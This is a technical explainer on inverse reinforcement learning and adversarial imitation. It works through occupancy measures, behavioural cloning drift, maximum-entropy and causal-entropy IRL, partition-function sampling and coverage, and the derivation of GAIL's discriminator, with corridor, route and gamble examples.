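# Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation: how discriminators train agents, why training is unstable, and what coverage it needs

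## Learning from demonstrations and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns a skill from recorded examples, called demonstrations, of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained model. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the objective behind them, usually as a reward function. Adversarial imitation grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. The best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning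 (GAIL).

Demonstrations are useful because people can often perform a task whose objective they cannot write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver weighs a safe following distance against speed, keeps away from the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. A programmer specifying a reward would have to put a number on each of these trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well.

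### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The standard model of a step-by-step task is the Markov decision process. For example, a delivery robot moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charger in C. The state s is the robot's current cell, and it always starts in A. In each state it takes an action a, either "forward" or "wait". Going forward moves it one cell along until it reaches C, where it stays whatever it does. Most real tasks also involve chance, so the general model includes a transition probability P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, which in this example is 1 for every step the robot spends in C and 0 elsewhere.

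A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, such as (A, forward), (B, forward), (C, forward), …. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always goes forward reaches C at step 2 and earns a return of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return.

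Much of the theory of imitation describes a policy by where it goes. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one, so ρ_π is a probability distribution. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains this using trajectories of random length. If every step has probability 1 − γ of being the last, ρ_π(s,a) is the probability that the robot's final pair is (s,a). The occupancy measures below are for an expert that always goes forward and an agent that waits half the time while it is in A.

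| Pair | Expert, ρ_E | Hesitant agent, ρ_π |
|---|---|---|
| (A, forward) | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| (A, wait) | 0 | 0.091 |
| (B, forward) | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| (C, forward) | 0.810 | 0.736 |

The expected return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. For the expert this gives 0.81/0.1 = 8.1, as before. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function, so an agent that matches ρ_E does as well as the expert even if the expert's reward function is unknown.

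Not every distribution over pairs is an occupancy measure. The frequency of a state has to equal the frequency with which the process starts there or arrives from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. These are the Bellman flow constraints. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, compare them to the conservation of traffic on a road network. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that dividing recovers the policy: π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′). For the hesitant agent in A this gives 0.091/0.182, or one half. The match between policies and occupancy measures is one-to-one with a small exception, which *Provably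 Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) handles explicitly: in a state the policy never reaches, the division is 0/0 and any action will do.

The constraints are linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. Return is also linear in ρ, although it is a complicated function of π. This is why many derivations in imitation learning switch from policies to occupancy measures and switch back at the end.

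### Behavioural cloning and its drift

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning with the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It usually selects the policy that maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the demonstrated pairs. It needs no reward, no knowledge of the transitions and no trial and error. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the late 1980s, among the method's earliest successes. ALVINN's neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

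The training states come from ρ_E, but the deployed agent visits states according to ρ_π. On a longer route, a cloned robot might take a wrong turn with probability 1% at each step, with no demonstration showing what to do after a wrong turn. Training has not determined how the robot behaves there, so one error tends to lead to others. If it never finds its way back, its chance of still being on the route after 100 steps is 0.99^100, about 37%. A test on fresh states from the expert's route would still show 99% accuracy. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) calls cloning conceptually simple and theoretically sound, but warns that small inaccuracies compound in this way. How fast the damage grows with the length of the task depends on the expert, the policy class and the training loss.

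Abbeel and Ng's baseline was a crude form of cloning that repeated the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random everywhere else. They tested it on a 128 by 128 grid where 30% of actions failed and produced a random move, so even an agent that copied the expert perfectly could land in cells that a few demonstrations had missed.

Comparing occupancy measures reveals this kind of drift, because the lost robot's ρ_π is positive for some state-action pairs where ρ_E is zero. But measuring ρ_π generally requires either running the agent or having a good model of the environment, and cloning requires neither.

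### The inverse problem and why it has too many answers

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's behaviour and asks which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For a reward that depends only on the state, their condition is short. Write r for the vector of rewards, P_E for the transition matrix under the expert's policy and P_a for the matrix when the agent takes action a everywhere. The expected returns from each state under the expert are V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r, and the expert's policy is optimal exactly when

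(P_E − P_a) V ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inequality means that the expert's action leads, on average, to next states at least as good as those any other action leads to. If r is zero everywhere, V is also zero and the inequality holds for every policy, so a zero reward can't explain why the expert behaves one way rather than another.

Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng and colleagues showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policies are optimal, where Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory, each +γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s′) from the next step, which is discounted by an extra factor of γ. For bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount.

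If Φ is 5 in B and 0 in A and C, the corridor's step from A to B now earns 4.5, and the step from B to the charger loses 5. Always going forward remains optimal and still earns 4.5 − 4.5 + 8.1 = 8.1, even though a reward that penalizes reaching the charger seems to contradict the robot's purpose.

More demonstrations give a better estimate of ρ_E, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A method therefore needs another rule to choose among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from inferior ones, and they admitted that this rule was a heuristic.

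### Matching features, and a game against the worst reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w whose absolute values sum to at most one. In driving, the features might record a collision or the current lane. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted sum of the features under policy π. The expected return is then w·μ(π), and for every allowed w

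|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

where μ_E is the expert's vector. An agent whose feature totals lie within ε of the expert's comes within ε of the expert's return, whatever the weights are.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats all previous policies by the widest margin and using reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε, at which point a random mixture of the policies it found matches μ_E to within ε. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights it finds need not be the expert's. The guarantee also depends on the features. If the true reward contains something they omit, the agent can fall short by an amount proportional to the omission.

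The feature expectation μ(π) is the average of φ over the occupancy measure ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ. If every state-action pair has its own feature, matching feature expectations means matching the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E.

Matching has a drawback that Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out in 2007: an agent that copies a mediocre expert's totals will be just as mediocre. They recast the task as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the agent's policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make the agent look worst beside the expert:

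v = max_π min_w [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ], with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

The value v is never negative. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, v is the same whichever player moves first, and if the weights are chosen first, some policy does at least as well as the expert under them. The value can also be positive, for example when one policy scores higher than the expert on every feature and so beats the expert under any non-negative weights.

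That advantage comes entirely from requiring non-negative weights, which amounts to knowing in advance which features are good. Without that knowledge, one can add the negative of each feature to the list. The opponent can then penalise a deviation in either direction, so the best achievable v is zero and the game reduces to matching again.

Syed and Schapire solved the game by repeated play. In each round the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, then raises the weight on features where that policy trails the expert and lowers it where the policy leads. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in the bound for Abbeel and Ng's method. A year later Syed and colleagues wrote the same game as a single linear program over occupancy measures and solved it up to a hundred times faster. Both methods optimise the same objective and estimate μ_E from a finite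 set of demonstrations, and neither can repair a bad estimate. GAIL kept the two players but replaced the fixed features with a neural-network classifier.

### Comparing distributions, and coverage

To say how far ρ_π is from ρ_E one needs a measure of difference between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under a distribution p, of the logarithm of how much more probable p makes each outcome than q does:

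KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The order of its arguments matters. In the corridor, the expert visits each of its three pairs 1.1 times as often as the hesitant agent does, so KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = log 1.1, about 0.095. The reverse, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), is infinite because the agent sometimes waits in A and the expert never does. Behavioural cloning, as defined above, minimises a KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the agent's, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

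The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. For the two robots it is roughly 0.033. If two distributions share no outcomes, their divergence is exactly log 2, no matter how far apart those outcomes are physically.

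A distribution's support is the set of pairs to which it gives positive probability. The density ratio at a pair is the pair's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another, most often ρ_E/ρ_π. In the corridor, this ratio is 1.1 on the expert's three pairs and 0 on (A, wait). One distribution covers another if it gives positive probability to every pair that the other does. Stricter definitions require that probability to be sufficiently large. Coverage need not be mutual. The hesitant agent covers the expert, but the expert does not cover the agent.

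The concentrability coefficient puts a number on coverage. It is the largest density ratio between a target distribution and the data:

C = max over (s,a) of ρ_target(s,a) / ρ_data(s,a)

If the expert visits some pair 20% of the time and that pair makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio for the pair is 200, so C is at least 200. A dataset of 10,000 recorded pairs would contain it about ten times. If the data distribution gives the pair zero probability, C is infinite.

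### Where the agent's data come from

Demonstrations supply samples from ρ_E. Most methods also need data on what happens when the agent, or someone else, acts. In online interaction, the agent runs its current policy in the environment and learns from the resulting trajectories, which are samples from ρ_π. This requires a lot of interaction, because each policy update makes the old samples slightly out of date.

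A replay buffer saves effort by storing past interaction for reuse. It mixes data from the agent's earlier policies, so its distribution differs from the current ρ_π, even though the agent keeps adding new experience. Learning about one policy from data that another produced is called off-policy learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts it with on-policy learning, where the two policies are the same.

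Learning from a fixed log is more restrictive still, because the agent cannot act in the environment during training. One or more other policies produced the data, which has distribution ρ_O. An online agent can try state-action pairs it has rarely visited, but an agent trained on a log cannot collect data on pairs that ρ_O doesn't cover. Most adversarial methods are online. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists seven adversarial methods, six of which train online.

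## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many behaviors can have the same feature totals. Suppose three routes lead to an office, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of riverside road, and an experienced driver's trips average 1.5 riverside miles. An agent that alternates between the second and third routes matches that average, and so does one that takes the third route on three trips in four and the first route otherwise. Abbeel and Ng's method would accept either agent.

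In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose among such candidates using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log p, is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the features. The two agents above have entropies of 0.69 and 0.56, while the highest entropy compatible with an average of 1.5 miles is 0.90.

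### From entropy to exponential reward

Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and f_E for the expert's average totals. The problem is to maximise

−Σ_τ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ_τ p(τ) f(τ) = f_E and Σ_τ p(τ) = 1.

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a vector w for the features and a number λ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

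−log p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ_τ exp(w·f(τ)).

The multipliers w act as reward weights, so w·f(τ) is the return of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The normalising sum Z is called the partition function.

This model gives a low but nonzero probability to an expert's occasional bad trip, which a method that assumes a perfect expert cannot explain. The zero reward also no longer explains all behavior, because it now predicts that every trajectory is equally likely. The maximum-entropy principle selects one distribution over trajectories, but several rewards may produce it. For example, if all trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to every reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when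 each exponential is divided by Z.

The maximum-entropy model applies the exponential to whole trajectories, while some Bayesian methods apply it to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. The action-level model gives one path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two share their first step. It also gives different probabilities for the journey back. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

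### Fitting the weights

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under this model is

L(w) = w·f_E − log Z(w).

Differentiating log Z gives Σ_τ f(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z, which is the average of f under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = f_E − Σ_τ p(τ) f(τ),

the expert's feature counts minus the agent's expected counts. If the expert drives more riverside miles than the agent, the weight on riverside miles goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the counts match, so maximising likelihood and maximising entropy under the matching constraint give the same answer. L is also concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum.

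In the office example, w is a single number. At w = 0 each route has probability 1/3, the agent averages 1 mile and the gradient is 0.5. A step of that size gives w = 0.5, an average of 1.32 miles and a new gradient of 0.18. To find where this ends, let x = e^w. The routes then have relative weights 1, x and x², and the matching condition is

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5, or x² − x − 3 = 0.

The positive solution is x ≈ 2.303, so w ≈ 0.834 and Z ≈ 8.606. The route probabilities are about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If the driver always took the third route, the average would be 2 and no finite weight would match it, because every finite weight gives the other two routes some probability.

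If each state-action pair has its own feature, the gradient becomes (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(1 − γ). The update then raises the reward for pairs the expert visits more often than the agent and lowers it for pairs the agent visits more often.

### Random transitions and causal entropy

The derivation above treats p as a free choice among distributions over trajectories, but when transitions are random, an agent can choose only its actions, not their outcomes. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4.

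For such tasks Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory:

p(τ) ∝ exp(w·f(τ)) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

They offered this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, but in the gamble its effect is large. Winning gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, losing gets 0.9, and the safe action gets e ≈ 2.72. The model therefore predicts that the agent gambles 70% of the time and wins 86% of those gambles, although the true chance of winning is 10% under any policy.

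Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the model by changing which entropy it maximises. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far:

H(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ].

The transition probabilities stay fixed. With the same feature constraints and multipliers as before, the agent's problem for a given reward is to maximise

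E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

The solution works backwards from the end. At a last decision with payoffs Q(a), the agent maximises Σ_a π(a)(Q(a) − log π(a)). The calculation that gave the exponential over trajectories now gives π(a) ∝ exp Q(a), and the maximum achieved is log Σ_a exp Q(a). Repeating the argument one step earlier each time yields the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

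V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in s. The second line has a log-sum-exp where ordinary Bellman equations have a maximum over actions. The equations are called "soft" because the log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. In the gamble, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0.4 for the risky one, so V is 1.44 and the agent takes the risky action 35% of the time.

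The 2008 approximation, written in the same way, replaces the average Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) with log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp V(s′). The log expression is never smaller than the average, and it is much larger when a rare outcome is very good. The two are equal if transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues warn that the plain exponential holds only in deterministic environments, but they give the 2008 formula for random ones.

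### The algorithm and its inner planning problem

Both versions of the method repeat the same loop:

1. Compute the reward of every state-action pair from the current weights.
2. Run a backward pass that applies the Bellman-type equations until the values settle, and read off the agent's policy.
3. Run a forward pass that starts from the initial states and follows the policy and the transition probabilities, adding up how often the agent visits each state.
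4. Subtract the agent's feature counts from the expert's, and move the weights in that direction.

The second step requires solving a complete planning problem after every change to the reward. It also requires the transition probabilities, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

On a road network the transitions are known, because the map shows where each turn leads. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh, using over 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. To save time, they restricted the model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths. Their demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The predicted fastest route shared 72.4%, and an action-level model's route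 shared 77.3%.

The reward need not be linear. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network with parameters θ to compute it. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇_θ L = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} ( ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a) ) ∇_θ r_θ(s,a).

The difference in visits is the error signal for each reward, and backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, passes it to the parameters. This removes the need for hand-designed features, but the likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues still solve the whole planning problem at every update.

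Much of the available software computes step 3 of the loop incorrectly. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate its marginals, the expected visits to each state. Ziebart confirmed this to them, and most implementations online follow the same algorithms. In the gamble example, the forward pass uses the true transition probabilities and counts 10% of gambles as wins, but 86% are wins in the model's own distribution. The resulting update is therefore not the gradient of the model's likelihood. In the extreme case where the starting state and every transition are uniformly random, the published algorithms return the same visit counts for every reward.

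Snoswell and colleagues derived an exact algorithm and tested it with 50 demonstrations on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid of slippery ice. They measured how much true value, summed over states, an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the real one. The loss was 55 with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 version and 597 with a 2010 revision of it. This was a single small, highly random environment, where the approximation should do worst. The exact algorithm doesn't remove the optimism about luck, which comes from the 2008 objective. Causal entropy changes the objective, and its forward pass correctly uses the true transitions.

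### The partition function at scale

Almost all of the computation goes into the partition function Z or its gradient. An agent with four actions has 4^100, or about 10^60, possible action sequences over 100 steps, so adding up the trajectories one by one is infeasible. In a deterministic task without discounting, V(s) is the logarithm of the partition function for trajectories starting at s, so the backward pass computes the sum without listing its terms. However, it must store and repeatedly update a value for every state.

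The partition function Z can be infinite. If a driver can circle a block any number of times before arriving, Z includes terms for every number of laps. If a junction has two possible loops, each with reward −c where c > 0, routes with n laps contribute a total proportional to (2e^(−c))^n. The sum therefore diverges when c ≤ log 2 ≈ 0.69, even though every loop has a negative reward.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) saw this problem as sudden spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. They controlled it by carefully choosing the initialisation, learning rates and stopping rules. Their road network had 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million routes that Google Maps users had driven or ridden. To make planning feasible, they split the world into regions with separate reward models, merged road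 segments that offered no choice of turn, and started the backward pass from the values of the best paths. Their final method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the soft policy for a limited number of steps, called the horizon, and then follows the single best path. With an unlimited horizon, it reduces to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than an unlimited one.

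The final model had 360 million reward parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Worldwide, it predicted 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%. The gain for mopeds and scooters was 24.1%, but they measured it only in nine test cities and their surroundings.

Most of the improvement came from the richer reward model. In the nine test areas, the maximum-entropy method matched 45.2% of driving routes with a linear reward and 50.1% with the largest reward model. Using the new planner, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, with the largest reward model raised the match rate to 50.3%.

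Learning a reward suited this application better than learning a policy. One reward per road segment works for every destination, and an ordinary shortest-path search can find the route for each request, whereas a policy would need the destination as an extra input. The learned reward can fit behaviour well both by capturing preferences and by correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the resulting penalty.

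### Estimating the partition function from samples

A robot arm has continuous joint angles, and nobody may know exactly how the objects it touches will move. Without a table of states or transition probabilities, the exact backward pass is not available. Importance sampling offers another way to obtain Z. It rewrites the sum over all trajectories as an average over trajectories from a sampler q:

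Z(w) = E_{τ∼q}[ exp(w·f(τ)) / q(τ) ].

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory. With M sampled trajectories, the gradient estimate is

∇L(w) ≈ f_E − Σ_j u_j f(τ_j) / Σ_j u_j, where u_j = exp(w·f(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

For continuous trajectories, the sum in Z becomes an integral and q a probability density. In either case q(τ) contains the unknown transition probabilities. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arranged for them to cancel. Instead of maximising entropy, they minimised KL(P‖Q), where Q is the trajectory distribution of a chosen baseline policy, while keeping each feature total within a small tolerance of the expert's. The solution is

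P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ_τ Q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)).

Q and the sampler's distribution q contain the same product of transition probabilities, since both policies act in the same environment. That product cancels in the importance weight Q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / q(τ), leaving the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied by exp(w·f(τ)). The agent can compute this weight from recorded trajectories.

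Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL on a 50 by 50 grid with ten expert demonstrations. Using ten more trajectories from a uniformly random policy, it learned a reward close to the true one. A maximum-entropy method that first had to learn the transitions from samples failed to recover the large reward at the goal. Snoswell and colleagues showed that relative entropy IRL is identical to the 2008 model if all trajectories have the same length and the baseline policy is uniform. It therefore also gives too much probability to trajectories that depend on lucky transitions.

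### When the sampler misses the best trajectories

The sampler's coverage limits how accurate the estimate can be. In the office example, suppose the sampler takes the first two routes equally often and never takes the third. At the correct weight of 0.834, the true gradient is zero. But the sampled routes have relative weights of 1 and 2.303, so the estimated average is 2.303/3.303, or 0.70 miles, and the estimated gradient is 0.80. Gradient ascent therefore raises the weight above 0.834. The estimated average cannot exceed 1, the most riverside miles on any sampled route, so the estimated gradient stays above 0.5 and the weight grows without limit. More samples from the same two routes would not help.

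A small amount of coverage removes the bias in the limit of many samples but leaves large errors in practice. Suppose the sampler takes the third route with probability 1% and divides the rest evenly. In a batch of 100 trips, the estimates at the correct weight depend almost entirely on how often the third route happens to appear:

| Appearances of the third route | Probability | Estimated average (miles) | Estimated gradient |
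|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.69 | −0.19 |

The sampler must cover the trajectories that are likely under the current reward. The largest ratio between the two distributions here is 0.616/0.01, or about 62. This ratio is a concentrability coefficient for whole trajectories, and it can become enormous in long tasks. For example, a policy that chooses uniformly among four actions follows any particular sequence of 50 actions with probability 4^(−50), or about 10^(−30). The grid experiment avoided the worst of this, probably because each trajectory started in a random cell, which spread out the samples from the beginning.

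The ideal sampler, q(τ) ∝ exp(w·f(τ)), changes with w, so no fixed sampler suits every reward that arises during training. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore updates the sampler along with the reward. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, samples trajectories from it, and uses them to update the reward. It then improves the policy a little further instead of solving a complete planning problem for each reward. A later paper showed that this scheme is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network.

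Finn and colleagues found that the objective frequently became unbounded with small batches, as in the office example. They prevented this by adding the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. The set then always contains some behaviour as good as the expert's, so the agent's estimated counts can match the expert's. Importance weights require the probability of each demonstration, which is unknown, so they approximated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

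"Guided Cost Learning" compared its method with relative entropy IRL on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Both methods used a neural-network cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Both also started from a sampler that roughly tracked the average demonstration, but only guided cost learning kept adapting it. Guided cost learning succeeded every time at placing a dish in a rack, while relative entropy IRL never did. When pouring almonds, guided cost learning got 84.7% of them into the target cup, compared with 10% for relative entropy IRL.

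Even with an adaptive sampler, the learned cost function was not valid everywhere. When Finn and colleagues discarded the pouring policy and trained a new one from scratch on the finished cost function, the score fell from 84.7% to 34%. They thought this happened because the cost function's training samples came from a limited region, so it explained the demonstrations only locally. The original policy, trained alongside the cost function, had stayed in that region, but a new policy starting elsewhere had to rely on the cost function where it had few training samples.

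## How GAIL replaces the reward with a discriminator

The methods so far learn a reward and then search for a policy that does well under it. If the aim is only to imitate, learning the reward is an intermediate step that takes a lot of computation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out which policy this procedure produces and found a way to train that policy directly.

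### From a learned cost to a distance

Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards, so c(s,a) = −r(s,a). They allow any function of the state and action as a cost, with no hand-chosen features. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for the cost that most favours the expert over the best competing policy:

max_c { min_π [ Σ ρ_π c − H(π) ] − Σ ρ_E c − ψ(c) }

The sums run over all state-action pairs, and H is the causal entropy from the previous section, scaled by 1 − γ to match the normalised occupancy measures. The regulariser ψ is a convex penalty on cost functions. Without it, the learned cost function would easily overfit a few demonstrations because the set of candidates is so large.

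The next step uses the convex conjugate of a function f:

f*(x) = max_y [ x·y − f(y) ]

If a workshop sells y units at price x and spends f(y) on making them, f*(x) is its maximum profit. If f is zero for y between −1 and 1 and infinite elsewhere, the best choice is y = 1 or y = −1, depending on the sign of x, so f*(x) = |x|. If f is zero everywhere, nothing limits y, so f*(x) is infinite unless x = 0.

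For a fixed cost, the objective above is convex in ρ_π, because expected cost is linear and −H is strictly convex. For a fixed ρ_π, it is concave in c. The valid occupancy measures form a bounded convex set, so a minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

min_π { −H(π) + max_c [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ] } = min_π { −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) }

The inner maximum is the conjugate of ψ, evaluated at the gap between the two occupancy measures. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is therefore the same as minimising a convex function of that gap minus an entropy bonus. The learned cost and the final policy form a saddle point, meaning that neither can be improved while the other is held fixed. Strict convexity means only one policy is optimal for the learned cost.

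If ψ is constant, its conjugate is infinite unless ρ_π = ρ_E. The problem is then to maximise entropy subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state-action pair, and the costs are the dual variables. They act like the multipliers w in the previous section, but there is one for each state-action pair instead of one for each feature. The older algorithms, with their inner planning problem, solve the dual of this problem.

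### Why exact matching fails on finite data

One of Ho and Ermon's tasks is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its state has 17 continuous dimensions and its action has six, and the smallest dataset has four trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. The estimated ρ_E is zero everywhere except at those 200 or so points, so exact matching would require the agent to avoid every pair the recordings missed. Usually no policy could do this. If transitions are random, the recorded frequencies of next states differ by chance from the true probabilities, and the estimate violates the Bellman flow constraints. Exact matching also imposes one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many for a large environment.

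A different regulariser gives a more forgiving distance. Some choices of ψ reproduce methods from the first section:

| Costs that ψ allows | Resulting distance | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost, no penalty | Infinite unless ρ_π = ρ_E | Exact matching |
| Weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between average features | Abbeel and Ng |
| Weighted averages of features | Largest excess cost on any one feature | Syed and Schapire |
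| Any negative cost, with a penalty that depends on the expert's data | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to scale and a constant | GAIL |

The two feature-based methods scale to large environments but depend on well-chosen features. GAIL's regulariser removes that restriction.

### A classifier in place of the cost

The GAIL regulariser is an average over the expert's pairs:

ψ_GA(c) = Σ ρ_E g(c), with g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x),

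if c is negative everywhere, and infinity otherwise. The function g is smallest at x = −log 2 and rises to infinity as x approaches zero, so the regulariser strongly discourages near-zero costs on the expert's pairs. In the conjugate, the −x in g cancels the term −ρ_E c, which leaves

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = Σ max_{c<0} [ ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c) ].

Now write c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1:

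ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_D { Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D) }

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that receives equal numbers of expert and agent pairs and outputs D(s,a), the probability that a pair came from the expert. D is the discriminator. (In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that the pair came from the agent.)

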